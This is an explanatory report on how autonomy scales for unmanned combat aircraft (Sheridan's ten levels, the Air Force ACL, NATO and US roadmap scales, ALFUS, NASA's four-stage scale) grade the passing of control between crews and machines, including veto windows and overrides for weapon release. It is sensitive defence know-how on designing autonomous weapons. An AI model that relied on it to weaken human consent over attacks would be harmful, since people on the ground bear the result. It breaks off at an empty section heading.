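# Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Combat Aircraft: How Control Passes Between Human and Machine

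## What an autonomy level grades, and the kinds of control handoff

An unmanned combat aircraft carries weapons or supports combat with no one aboard. A remote crew flies it, or software does, or the two divide the work. An autonomy level is a step on a scale that describes this division, from a person doing everything over a radio link to a machine doing everything while people at most watch. Most of the difficulty lies in the intermediate levels, where control passes back and forth during a single flight, human and machine may each be able to override the other, and someone has to decide in advance what the aircraft does if no one responds.

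Interest in the middle steps grew out of the limits of remote piloting. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American air-power think-tank, estimated that one round-the-clock patrol by aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper takes roughly 200 people, all of whom depend on a continuous high-bandwidth link that an enemy could jam. As a remedy, it proposed that unmanned aircraft fly with crewed fighters and do more of the work themselves.

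### The people and the phases of a sortie

*Muharip İHA’ların İnsanlı Savaş Uçaklarından Yönetilmesi İçin Gerekli Otonomi Seviyelerinin Belirlenmesi Üzerine*, a paper by Kasapoğlu, Demir and other engineers at Turkish Aerospace Industries on directing unmanned combat aircraft from crewed ones, describes who does what. A mission commander runs the operation from a command centre on the ground or in the air. The unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) pilot plans the flight and handles take-off, flight and landing, from the ground or from a command aircraft. A payload operator works the cameras and other sensors, and a communications technician looks after the links. When unmanned aircraft fly in formation with crewed fighters, a fighter pilot in the group directs them as mission leader. The ground crew, the only people who are ever next to the unmanned aircraft, fuel and arm it and help start it.

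So at least two people, the UAV pilot and the mission leader, may have a claim to control the same aircraft at once. A scale that refers only to "the human" does not specify which one.

This report divides a sortie, meaning one flight from start-up to shutdown, into eight phases. The first is engine start, when the ground crew are still close by. Taxi takes the aircraft from its parking place to the runway. At line-up it turns onto the runway near the threshold, the start of the usable strip, and points along the centreline. Early in the take-off roll, the run along the ground, the aircraft can still brake to a halt, but beyond some speed too little runway remains to stop. Lift-off is the moment the wheels leave the ground. Transit takes the aircraft to its working area, where it searches, jams or attacks during the mission phase. Landing lasts from the approach until the aircraft has slowed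 on the runway.

The boundaries matter because "automatic take-off" can begin at more than one of them. Software that takes control at the threshold must steer through the whole take-off roll, including in a crosswind, and may have to abort the take-off, whereas a human handles the roll if the software takes over at lift-off. The Turkish charts use both points, at different autonomy levels.

### Automation and autonomy

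A machine is usually called automated if it follows a script and autonomous if it chooses what to do. Heather Penney, a Mitchell Institute researcher, gave a washing machine as an example of automation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It runs its programmed cycle but cannot notice an unbalanced load and rebalance itself. Similarly, an ordinary autopilot holds a course well but cannot find its own way around a thunderstorm. Kasapoğlu and colleagues use nearly the same example and add that a human pilot must therefore stay in the cockpit to watch for what the autopilot cannot detect.

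Beyond the easy examples, authors distinguish automation from autonomy in different ways. Penney's group distinguished them by engineering technique, tying automation to deterministic programming, in which the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and autonomy to machine learning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, a doctrine publication that the ministry later replaced, distinguished them by the system's understanding. It defined an automated system as one that follows predefined rules in response to its sensors, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system had to grasp "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action from several alternatives. Its overall activity would be predictable, though its individual actions might not be.

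This sets a very high bar for autonomy. The doctrine noted that manufacturers often use "autonomous" for systems the British forces would call automated. It also said that fully autonomous weapon systems were many years away, if they ever arrived, and that the UK had no intention of developing them. Article 36, a disarmament organisation, complains in its commentary *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that such a pledge loses most of its value when the definition covers only machines that do not yet exist. The complaint has force, because a weapon could select and strike targets by fixed rules, with nobody approving the strike, and still count as automated under the British wording.

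A much lower standard for autonomy appears in the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a set of terms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) edited for a working group of government agencies and contractors. In this framework, an unmanned system operates autonomously if it receives a mission from outside and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction". Its level of autonomy is an index of how far it can perform its missions independently of people.

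These definitions can classify the same aircraft differently. In the Vietnam War, the AQM-34L Firebee flew low-level reconnaissance along a fixed course, using inertial navigation and a rudimentary autopilot, with no pilot steering it in real time. It was automated under the British definition and Penney's, but its flights arguably meet NIST's definition of an autonomous operation, since it received its mission and flew it. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to perform, which would cover both the Firebee and far more sophisticated aircraft.

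The NIST approach is the most practical for reading the scales, because levels mostly grade who acts and who may stop the action, rather than how intelligent the system is. A very capable planning program that may only make suggestions has no control, while a simple timer that releases a load with no way to cancel it has complete control of that one function.

### Sheridan's ten levels

Early thinking about the division of work assigned whole tasks to either people or machines. A list that Fitts published in 1951 set out what people do better (improvising, exercising judgment) and what machines do better (responding quickly, applying force smoothly). In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank instead treated the operator's part as something that varies with the degree of automation.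 Sheridan later wrote in his textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that their levels of automation were meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

Sheridan restated the scale in 1992. In paraphrase, with the human's position added, it runs as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Where that leaves the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Does everything |
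| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Gives or withholds consent |
| 6 | Waits a limited time, then acts | Has a veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Can at most override afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human on request | Must ask in order to find out |
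| 9 | Acts, then informs the human if it decides to | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | Has no part |

The steps between levels differ in size and in what they measure. Levels 2 to 4 grade advice, levels 5 and 6 grade permission, and levels 7 to 9 grade reporting. Moving from level 3 to 4 reduces the number of options the machine offers, while moving from 5 to 6 changes the operator's silence from a refusal into consent.

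Suppose an aircraft detects a storm ahead and proposes a turn, but the UAV pilot is busy with something else for half a minute. At level 5, which engineers call management by consent, the aircraft holds its course because nobody has approved the turn. At level 6, management by exception, with a ten-second veto window, it turns when the ten seconds run out. Level 6 is probably safer in this case. But if the aircraft proposes to release a weapon, the same silence at level 6 leads to an attack that no one approved. If the link is lost, a veto cannot reach the aircraft, and unless the designers have written a separate rule for outages, the aircraft may proceed as if the pilot had agreed.

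Sheridan's levels 7 to 9 specify what the human is told after the machine acts, but not whether the human can undo the action. An eight-level NASA scale from 2003 explicitly includes the power to override after the fact at two of its levels. How useful that power is depends on whether the action can be reversed, as a turn can be but a bomb release cannot.

Critics say the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose. The textbook replies that the original report was never meant to give any. That seems fair, but it means that a level number alone doesn't show that an arrangement is safe.

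Later aircraft scales also borrow from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, has six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). An earlier SAE summary sheet puts the main break between levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over monitoring the road from the driver. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on one journey. It also describes the roles that the design expects the driver and the system to play, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged is still the driver. J3016 leaves out automatic emergency braking because a momentary intervention does not change who is driving. This exclusion is reasonable for cars, but an aircraft scale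 that copied it would leave out sudden automatic manoeuvres to avoid a collision, which are the clearest case of a machine overriding a human.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three simpler terms make some of the same distinctions. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot complete an action without human input or consent. A human on the loop watches while the machine acts and can step in. A human out of the loop cannot intervene in time. Sheridan's levels 1 to 5 put the human in the loop, and level 6 puts the human on it. At level 7 the human could be on or out of the loop, depending on whether they can override the machine in time. By level 10 the human is clearly out of the loop.

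One person can hold two of these positions at once. In the Mitchell Institute's plan, the fighter pilot is on the loop for flight, monitoring the unmanned aircraft and directing it only as necessary, but any use of weapons still requires human consent. Calling such an aircraft "human on the loop" without naming the function would omit the consent requirement for weapons, which is the part most people care about.

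### Three kinds of handoff

A handoff is the moment when control of a function passes from one controller to another. The most familiar kind is from human to machine, as when a UAV pilot lines the aircraft up, checks that its systems are healthy and engages the automatic take-off. The pilot can choose when to hand over control and can wait if something looks wrong.

Handoffs from machine to human are harder, because the machine often gives up control when it meets something it cannot handle. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them, and examined the standard practice of leaving that operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Under that practice, a UAV pilot takes over an aircraft that is already in trouble, perhaps after only watching it for a long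 time.

In a station-to-station handoff, control passes between two groups of people, and the autonomy level need not change. In what the UK Ministry of Defence described as remote-split operations, one crew launches and recovers the aircraft near its base, and another flies the mission from somewhere else. In its example, a crew connects by fibre-optic cable to a satellite ground station in Germany, and from there by satellite to a Reaper that took off from a Mediterranean base and is working over the Middle East. Distance is one reason to split the job, because commands over such links arrive late. The Mitchell Institute notes that reducing the delay requires a pilot stationed forward with a direct line-of-sight link. The two stations must agree on which has control, and their switches and levers must match when it passes. A scale that describes one human and one computer can't record these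 details of the handoff.

When the link is lost, control passes from human to machine without anyone choosing it. Under British doctrine, staff officers were asked to explain that an aircraft in this state is not completely uncontrolled, since it may circle or climb to regain the signal, return to its departure base or fly to a safe area. The Mitchell Institute says the aircraft will "go stupid", for instance by flying a triangular pattern until fuel runs low and then heading home. The two accounts are compatible because a procedure that is adequate for recovering the aircraft can still be useless for finishing the mission.

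In an override, unlike a handoff, the party losing control does not have to agree. The strongest override in NIST's terminology is the emergency stop, which cuts power to all moving functions, takes precedence over every other control and stays in force until an operator resets it. NIST adds that an unmanned aircraft may have this function only while it is on the ground, because cutting power in flight would destroy the aircraft. In the air, prepared emergency procedures must replace it. Lift-off is therefore a boundary for overrides as well as for handoffs, after which a person can no longer stop everything and can only command the aircraft to do something else.

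Evidence on these arrangements comes from written scales and rules, simulator experiments, flight tests and accident reports, and none of these can replace the others. A written scale or rule describes what is intended, such as giving a pilot ten seconds to object, but cannot show that ten seconds is enough. A simulator experiment can test that on real operators, though with no real aircraft at stake. A flight test shows that one aircraft completed one handoff in that day's conditions, which is little evidence about a fault that appears once in a thousand flights. Accident reports show, often second by second, how an arrangement failed in use, but investigators start from flights that went wrong, so the reports cannot give the rate at which the same arrangement works.

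## Scales that give the whole aircraft one level

Sheridan's ten levels grade one decision at a time. A defence ministry comparing aircraft programmes would rather have one figure per aircraft, and from about 2000 several organisations built scales to provide it. Some of these scales measure how capable the aircraft is, and others measure how little the human does. An aircraft can therefore rise many levels on one kind of scale while staying at the same level on the other.

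### The Autonomous Control Levels

The most finely graded of these scales, the Autonomous Control Levels (ACL), came out of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. According to the Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), a Pentagon initiative on fixed-wing aircraft needed a metric for autonomy in 2000. Bruce Clough, an engineer at the laboratory, described the scale's development in *Metrics, Schmetrics!*, a paper in NIST's workshop proceedings, *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* (2002). The long-term aim was unmanned aircraft that could replace piloted ones on any conceivable mission, but nobody could tell how close a given design came.

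Clough's team wanted a scale that senior managers could understand from a couple of slides, and that covered past, present and future systems with levels fine enough to show the effect of research spending. None of these requirements concerned the safety of a handoff or who may override whom. The ACL were a tool for steering research budgets, and many of the difficulties with them come from using them for other purposes.

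Clough made the usual distinction between automatic systems, which follow their programming, and autonomous ones, which make choices. A cruise missile is automatic because people made all its choices before launch. He also separated autonomy from intelligence, citing bacteria as stupid but quite autonomous and his three-year-old daughter as very smart but mostly not autonomous. An aircraft at the bottom of his own scale flies a wholly preplanned mission, so it has no autonomy by his definition. The lower levels instead measure how well the aircraft copes with faults.

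Clough's team searched for existing metrics for a month and found two. Los Alamos National Laboratory rated robots on how they move, gather energy and protect themselves, a scheme general enough to plot an ant, a human and a toaster on the same chart. Clough rejected it because a remotely piloted aircraft and an autonomous one flying the same mission would get the same score. Draper Laboratory rated mobility control, task planning and situational awareness on three separate axes. When Clough's team tried this metric on a simple control system for several aircraft, the system reached the top of all three axes, so a more capable system could not score any higher.

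So the team drew up its own chart, with levels from 0 to 10 and columns for perception, decision-making, and communication with others. The table paraphrases this first version and shows what people still have to do.

| Level | What the aircraft does | What people outside it do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Senses its own attitude and sends back a camera view | Fly it |
| 1 | Carries out a preplanned mission | Send low-level commands and ask for status |
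| 2 | Checks its own health and carries stored alternative plans, such as an abort | Send approvals, aborts or a change of plan |
| 3 | Compensates for a limited set of failures | Monitor its health, replan and upload new waypoints |
| 4 | Senses threats and compensates for most failures | Analyse the threats and set its flight corridors |
| 5 | Replans its path to a new destination and predicts failures | Accept or reject each new plan |
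| 6 | Coordinates with other aircraft and replans around threats | Reject a plan by exception |
| 7 | Cooperates with other aircraft and replans continuously | Supply outside data on traffic |
| 8 | Optimises the mission of a whole group | Abort, recall or set a new overall goal |
| 9 | Optimises the group's tactics, with no central control | Nothing, "if desired" |
| 10 | Performs like a human | Nothing specified |

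The important change for control is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the aircraft proposes a new route and waits for the crew's consent. At level 6 it assumes that the crew accept unless they object, so they have only a veto. Silence changes from withholding consent to giving it, as it does between Sheridan's levels 5 and 6, but the chart gives no time limit for the veto and ties the change to a jump in capability. An aircraft reaches level 6 by coordinating with other aircraft, which is no obvious reason to give its crew less say over its route.

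The first chart also has no entry for take-off, landing or weapon release. An aircraft could in principle meet every condition of level 8 whether humans approved all of its shots or none. An ACL number, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether an aircraft can fire without human approval.

Clough's own complaints were that the chart limited aircraft to tactical thinking and that one column mixed cooperation with communication, "a 'what' with a 'how'". One of the laboratory's engineers then pointed out that if software was to replace a pilot's decisions, the scale could draw on research into human decisions. The revised chart therefore grades each level on the four steps of the observe, orient, decide and act loop, a model first used to show how to decide and act faster than an enemy. For example, an aircraft observes when it picks up an unexpected radar, orients when it works out that its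 route passes within the radar's range, decides when it chooses a detour, and acts when it flies the detour.

This made the weak points easier to see, since a machine might observe very well but decide badly, and two aircraft with the same overall level could fail at different steps. But all four steps describe the machine's own performance. The loop has no step for requesting permission, so consent has to be arranged somewhere between deciding and acting.

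The distance between levels is also uneven. Clough drew the first chart's levels as exponentially harder to reach technically. A group of researchers, programme managers and contractors judged this difficulty without measuring it, so ACL numbers can't be meaningfully averaged, and level 4 can't be described as twice as autonomous as level 2.

### Existing and planned aircraft in the US roadmaps

The Pentagon's 2002 roadmap used the ACL to make a forecast, plotting level against year from 1955 to 2025. The chart showed three existing types, the Pioneer, the Predator and the Global Hawk. On the same trend, it placed the planned Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles (UCAV) of the Air Force and Navy and the Army's planned Unmanned Combat Armed Rotorcraft (UCAR), a helicopter. The chart's labels start with "remotely guided" at level 1 and rise through self-diagnosis, adapting to failures and replanning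 a route on board. Level 5 adds coordination within a group, and level 10 is fully autonomous swarms.

The roadmap's levels differ slightly from Clough's. His first chart puts remote piloting at 0 and coordination between aircraft at 6, while the roadmap puts them at 1 and 5, so an ACL number quoted without its edition could be off by one in either direction.

The Global Hawk shows how little automatic flight adds to an aircraft's level on the scale. The Department of Defense described this large reconnaissance aircraft as having operated completely autonomously from take-off through its landing roll-out. On Clough's first chart, though, such a flight earns only level 1 or 2 if the route and the alternatives are fixed beforehand, plus perhaps another level or two for handling faults. The handoffs at the runway add almost nothing to the level, although they matter a great deal to people nearby.

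The planned combat aircraft needed abilities from the middle of the scale. The roadmap scheduled two unmanned aircraft of the X-45 programme, the Air Force's UCAV demonstrator, to fly in formation in summer 2003, with aerial refuelling to follow. Clough's first chart places both abilities at level 5. The UCAR programme was due to show several aircraft finding, identifying and attacking targets together in 2007 or 2008, which would need the cooperation of levels 6 and 7. These were plans, so a point on a trend line for an aircraft that has not flown shows only the level it is meant to reach.

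The roadmap called for higher levels partly because weapon delivery requires many decisions in a short time, and partly to reduce crashes. It attributed 70 percent of non-combat aircraft losses to human error and suggested that software corrections after each accident could bring such losses close to zero in the long run. But in its own figures for unmanned aircraft, human and ground errors caused only 17 percent of the combined mishaps of the Predator, Pioneer and Hunter, compared with 37 percent for power and propulsion and 26 percent for flight control. A higher autonomy level does not fix a failed engine, and it adds software to the flight controls, which were already the second-largest cause of mishaps.

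The same document contains another set of levels, in which higher numbers mean more control from the ground. The Tactical Control System, a common software package for ground stations, offered five levels of control over an aircraft. At level 1 a station only receives imagery second-hand, and at level 5 it has full control from take-off to landing. "Level 5" in this document can therefore mean either an aircraft that replans its own route or a ground station with full control.

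The 2002 roadmap listed airlift, strike and air-to-air combat as possible missions for unmanned aircraft. The next edition, covering 2005 to 2030, forecast all three within two decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*

### Three shorter scales

Eleven levels are a lot to remember, and later scales were shorter. The NATO Industrial Advisory Group, through which defence companies advise the alliance, set out four levels in 2004:

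1. A remotely controlled system depends on the operator's input.
2. An automated system follows fixed, preprogrammed functions.
3. An autonomous, non-learning system pursues goals under a fixed set of rules.
4. An autonomous, learning system can change its rules of behaviour, within outer limits that it cannot change.

This scale ranks aircraft by where their behaviour comes from. Its definitions mention the operator at level 1 but not at higher levels, so a learning aircraft at level 4 could still need consent for every attack, while a preprogrammed aircraft at level 2 could attack with nobody watching. The scale is useful to engineers who certify the software, because a system that changes its own rules is much harder to test, but a UAV pilot can't use it to decide when to intervene.

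The US Defense Department's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* of 2011 also has four levels, which it defines by the human's role. In a human-operated system, a person makes all the decisions. A human-delegated system performs functions such as automatic flight control on its own once a person has switched them on. A human-supervised system carries out a wide range of activities under general direction and can start actions within its assigned tasks in response to what it senses. A fully autonomous system turns goals into tasks without human involvement, although a person can still step in in an emergency or change the goals.

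Under this scale, a human can still override a "fully autonomous" aircraft, whereas at Sheridan's level 10 the computer ignores the human. The roadmap also acknowledged that the override might arrive after a considerable delay, which could make it too late to stop a weapon already on its way.

*Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Andrew Williams and Paul Scharre in 2015, contains a six-level version: human operated, human assisted, human delegated, human supervised, mixed initiative and fully autonomous. Four of the names match the 2011 roadmap. Human assisted, the extra level near the bottom, covers a machine that helps only while the person is also acting, as anti-skid brakes do. Under mixed initiative, near the top, human and machine can each start an action and must coordinate. The 2011 roadmap includes some of this in its supervised level, so "supervised" covers more there than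 in the six-level version.

Mixed initiative is the level most relevant to override because the machine can start an action that conflicts with what the human is doing, so it needs a rule for resolving conflicts. If the mission leader orders a left turn while the aircraft is turning right to avoid a missile, the label "mixed initiative" does not specify which turn the aircraft should make.

Kasapoğlu and colleagues, the Turkish engineers, credit the six levels to the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). The attribution is plausible because ONR had a research programme on unmanned combat aircraft by 2000. The National Academies' *Review of ONR's Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles Program* (2000) quotes the programme's assumption that a "human dictates the mission at high levels" while software agents handle the details, which is close to the supervised level. The shared names also suggest that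 the 2011 roadmap and the NATO volume drew on a common source. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't establish that ONR wrote the six definitions.

### ALFUS and the case for three scores

By the early 2000s the Air Force laboratory and the Army Science Board each had their own set of levels. NIST's working group, with contributions from Clough, set out to make them consistent. Huang, Albus and colleagues described the group's aims and argued that evaluating autonomy quantitatively requires a sound technical basis, and that levels must account for task complexity, human interaction and environmental difficulty.

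The resulting ALFUS framework rates an unmanned system on three axes: mission complexity (how demanding the task is), environmental complexity (the conditions), and human independence (how little the system needs people). Separate axes are useful for comparing, for example, two aircraft that each fly for an hour without instructions. One crosses empty sea in clear weather, while the other flies down a valley under jamming, looking for a moving vehicle. A scale based only on human input would give both the same level, though the second aircraft's task is far harder.

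At the top of the framework, NIST requires self-sufficient situational awareness, the ability to build the most detailed map the mission needs, adaptation to extreme terrain and climate, and independence from the communication link with the operator. Much of this suits ground robots, and Army organisations made up a large part of the group. An aircraft at 10,000 metres meets few obstacles, so a fair environmental score for it would have to give more weight to weather, air traffic and jamming.

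An aircraft that scores well on independence from the link can carry on after losing contact with its operators. This is plainly an advantage for navigation. Whether it is an advantage for weapons depends on whether the aircraft may attack without consent, which none of the three axes was designed to measure. The human independence axis records how much people do, so two aircraft with the same score could have quite different rules on who can stop them.

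ALFUS also makes some use of a single autonomy level. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page on unmanned systems, describes it as a model for combining several test metrics into an autonomy level, rather than a specific test. NIST's framework volume also includes an "executive model" with its own treatment of the level of autonomy. Anyone who combines the scores has to choose weights, and a manufacturer and a safety regulator would probably choose different ones.

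### One aircraft on every scale

An unmanned combat aircraft might take off automatically, fly a route its crew planned beforehand and carry a stored plan for returning home, but release a weapon only when a human approves. The automated flying is ordinary. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air-power studies, notes that most long-endurance unmanned aircraft can take off and land automatically, usually with an operator on site to monitor them. JAPCC would call such an aircraft semi-autonomous as long as it works from commands and the human still makes the decisions.

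Two variants each change one thing in the basic design. In the first, the aircraft announces an attack and releases the weapon after ten seconds unless someone objects. In the second, weapon release still needs consent, but the aircraft can work out a new route when the weather or the threats change, and asks the crew to approve it. The placements below are a reading of the definitions, and some are arguable.

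| Scale | Basic aircraft | Ten-second veto window for weapons | Replans its own route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, first chart (0–10) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| NATO industrial group (1–4) | 2, automated | 2, automated | 3, autonomous, non-learning |
| 2011 US roadmap (1–4) | 2, human delegated | 3, human supervised | 3, human supervised |
| Six levels in the NATO volume (1–6) | 3, human delegated | 4, human supervised | 4, or 5 if it starts the change itself |
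| ALFUS (three scores) | Simple mission, moderate independence | Independence rises | Mission complexity and independence rise |

The basic aircraft gets a 2 on three of the scales, but these scores are not equivalent, because 2 is near the bottom of the ACL and halfway up the NATO industrial scale. The results for the veto window are more troubling. Most people would regard adding it as the decisive change, since the aircraft now attacks if the human stays silent. Yet it doesn't change the aircraft's level on the two scales that grade the machine's capability, and on the 2011 scale it changes the level by exactly as much as a better route planner would.

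The two human-centred scales have a separate problem, because someone has to decide which function sets the basic aircraft's single level. Its flight is delegated, but its weapon release is human operated. If the most automated function set the level, the aircraft would look more autonomous than its crew would consider it. If the least automated function did, the level would not reflect its automatic take-off.

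### The objection to levels, and the reply

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon on technology, made this kind of objection in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a study it completed in summer 2012 at the request of the deputy secretary of defense. The board started from the view that unmanned vehicles with even limited autonomous capabilities had proved their value, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. But it recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It also argued that levels imply a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission, when the division of work changes between functions and between phases of the mission.

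Scharre, who co-edited the NATO volume that contains the six levels, also argued in War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that the search for a unified framework of levels is futile. He proposed three independent dimensions: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it automates. The veto-window aircraft fits this scheme well, because only the command relationship has changed. The U.S. Air Force has described a goal of "flexible autonomy", in which control of tasks, functions and even entire vehicles passes back and forth between people and machines as circumstances change, so an aircraft built that way has no fixed level.

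The argument for levels is that people who buy, build and fly aircraft need a shared shorthand, and a rough one is better than none. Clough reported that after one budget cycle, managers had accepted the ACL as the tool for measuring programme goals, and laboratories, universities and companies had common ground for discussing them. RoboticLab compares autonomy levels with the readiness levels that engineers use for new technology, and adds that different regulations might apply at different levels. The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) also calls for a framework to create a shared understanding, though its version grades features of the aircraft separately.

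The reply works for budgets but is much weaker for crews. A manager deciding whether to fund onboard replanning or formation flying can use an ACL number without knowing who approves a shot, although Clough's evidence comes from his own scale after a single cycle. Shorthand helps a UAV pilot only if everyone in the conversation understands it the same way, and "level 2" doesn't specify whether the aircraft will fire or hold fire if the pilot doesn't respond. The phrase "delegated for flight, consent for weapons" is nearly as short and loses far less information.

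There is still no shorthand that everybody shares. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them at the drone-autonomy company Exyn Technologies, observed that people had been trying to define aerial autonomy since about 2002, "with each new iteration adding more straw to the pile". They proposed another set of levels and asked the industry to agree on it. In Australia, *Beyond the buzzwords* (Joyce, 2025) urged the air force to stop using "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms. Clough had made the same complaint about the trade press 23 years earlier.

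## Scales that give each function its own level

The phrase "delegated for flight, consent for weapons" gives flying one level and weapons another. A full scale built on this idea can divide the work by job, with separate levels for flying, navigating and releasing weapons. It can also divide each job into steps, such as noticing something, working out what it means, choosing a response and carrying it out, because a machine may do some of these steps much more independently than others.

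### Four stages within one function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Sheridan, who had co-written the ten levels of 1978, now helped to split each task into four stages, with a separate level for each:

- Information acquisition means sensing, monitoring and bringing things to a person's attention.
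- Information analysis means processing the data and predicting what comes next.
- Decision and action selection means choosing what to do.
- Action implementation means doing it.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is using fuel faster than planned. Reading the gauges is acquisition, and calculating that the aircraft can no longer reach its base is analysis. The pilot or the machine then selects another airfield, and the aircraft turns towards it. A designer could automate the first two stages completely and leave the choice of airfield to the UAV pilot. An ordinary autopilot divides the work differently, since the pilot chooses the course and the machine flies it.

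The revised Autonomous Control Levels and the 2000 model both have four steps, but the revised levels grade how well the machine performs each step, while the 2000 model grades how human and machine share it. The 2000 model therefore covers permission, since its levels for the last step include the computer asking for authority to proceed and a human overriding it.

The stages are not fully separate in practice. If the software shows a mission leader only three of nine possible targets, it has already made part of the decision, even though the leader still picks one and approves the attack. A high level of autonomy at the information stages can therefore weaken human consent at the final stage.

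### NASA's eight levels in four columns

The NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski turned the four stages into a detailed scale in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (2003). They needed to know how autonomous the flight management software should be for the Orbital Space Plane, a planned crewed spacecraft. They found plenty of tests of how clever a finished system was, but no method for choosing a level of autonomy during design. They also complained that much of the literature assumed complete autonomy was the goal.

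They borrowed the names observe, orient, decide and act for the stages and wrote eight levels for each. The table paraphrases them.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human gathers all data | Human does all analysis | Human ranks the options alone | Only the human can act |
| 2 | Human gathers data, computer as backup | Human analyses, computer as backup | Human ranks them, with the computer as a tool | Human acts, computer as backup |
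| 3 | Computer shows everything, unfiltered | Computer analyses, human interprets | Both rank them, human's ranking comes first | Computer acts after approval |
| 4 | Computer shows everything and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses and predicts, human interprets | Both rank them, computer's ranking comes first | Human has a veto window of preset length |
| 5 | Computer filters the data | Computer interprets, human shadows it | Computer ranks them, showing all results and reasons | Human has a veto window whose length depends on context |
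| 6 | Computer filters and prioritises the data | Computer interprets and shows all results | Computer shows a shortened list with reasons | Computer acts, informs the human and allows an override afterwards |
| 7 | Computer shows only that it is running | Computer shows results only in programmed circumstances | Computer shows a shortened list without reasons | As level 6, but the computer informs the human only if the context requires it |
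| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer acts and allows no human interaction |

The Act column is the most useful part for handoffs. The human loses the power of consent between levels 3 and 4, the veto between 5 and 6, and the power to override at level 8. Sheridan's scale has one level for a veto window, whereas NASA's has two. A window that depends on context could give a UAV pilot thirty seconds to reject a new route in quiet airspace and three seconds when a missile is approaching. This is sensible, but neither of NASA's veto levels sets a minimum, and the pilot has to find out each time how long the window is.

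The other three columns show what the human sees, which affects how much control the Act level gives them. An aircraft at Act 3 and Decide 7 cannot attack without approval, but it presents a shortened list of options and gives no reasons. Only the two levels together show that the person approving has the formal power to refuse but very little basis for doing so.

The team tried to keep the steps between levels roughly equal across the columns, but warned that a 5 under Act does not have the same costs or training requirements as a 5 under Orient. Averaging the four levels would therefore bring back the problem with whole-aircraft scales.

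### How the questionnaire assigns a level

NASA's team first put each function into one of the four columns. The function's designers, programmers and operators were then meant to fill in a questionnaire. The published example has 35 questions, most of them answered on a five-point scale. The team modelled the questionnaire on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to give reasons for their opinions of how an aircraft handles.

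The first version combined all the answers into one level. The team decided that this hid an important difference, because people may distrust a system that would be cheap and useful, or trust one that is not worth building. The form now produces two limits:

1. The trust limit depends on matters such as whether the designers can foresee every situation, whether the same inputs always give the same output, and whether a human who overrides the computer could produce a better answer.
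2. The cost/benefit limit depends on matters such as the time available, the amount of code, the danger to vehicle and crew, and how boring the job is for a person.

The lower of the two limits sets the level. If that is the trust limit, the team can either build to that level or try to raise the limit through testing and training. A "high" answer points towards more autonomy on some questions and less on others, which makes it harder to answer the form so that it gives a desired result.

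Proud and colleagues published trial results for 137 functions. Four of them make up a pad abort, the emergency escape when a launch goes wrong before lift-off.

| Step in a pad abort | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor (observe) | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Evaluate (orient) | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Execute (act) | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

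The team had not yet calibrated the form, so a score of 5 did not necessarily match level 5 on the scale, and the team could use the results only to rank functions against one another. If the scores did match the levels, the computer would show the crew all the data with the important items highlighted, do most of the analysis and choosing, and then start the escape without waiting, though a human could still override it.

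The appendix gives another reason for caution. The team reported that deciding tended to be the least autonomous stage in each phase of flight, but the observation functions have lower average scores than the decision functions in every phase except orbit. Of the 30 observation functions, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00. The scoring formula probably produced this uniformity, since engineers are unlikely to have trusted 29 different kinds of monitoring equally.

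For a combat aircraft, the bigger difficulty is the trust section's yes-or-no question about whether an override capability is required. Answering yes keeps the result at a level that allows an override. The form therefore cannot determine whether a human should be able to stop the machine, because someone has to decide that before filling it in. It has questions about the safety of the vehicle and its crew, but none about people on the ground.

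NASA kept working on the approach. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes a function-specific tool that the agency created to choose levels for the Crew Exploration Vehicle.

### A take-off abort on NASA's scale

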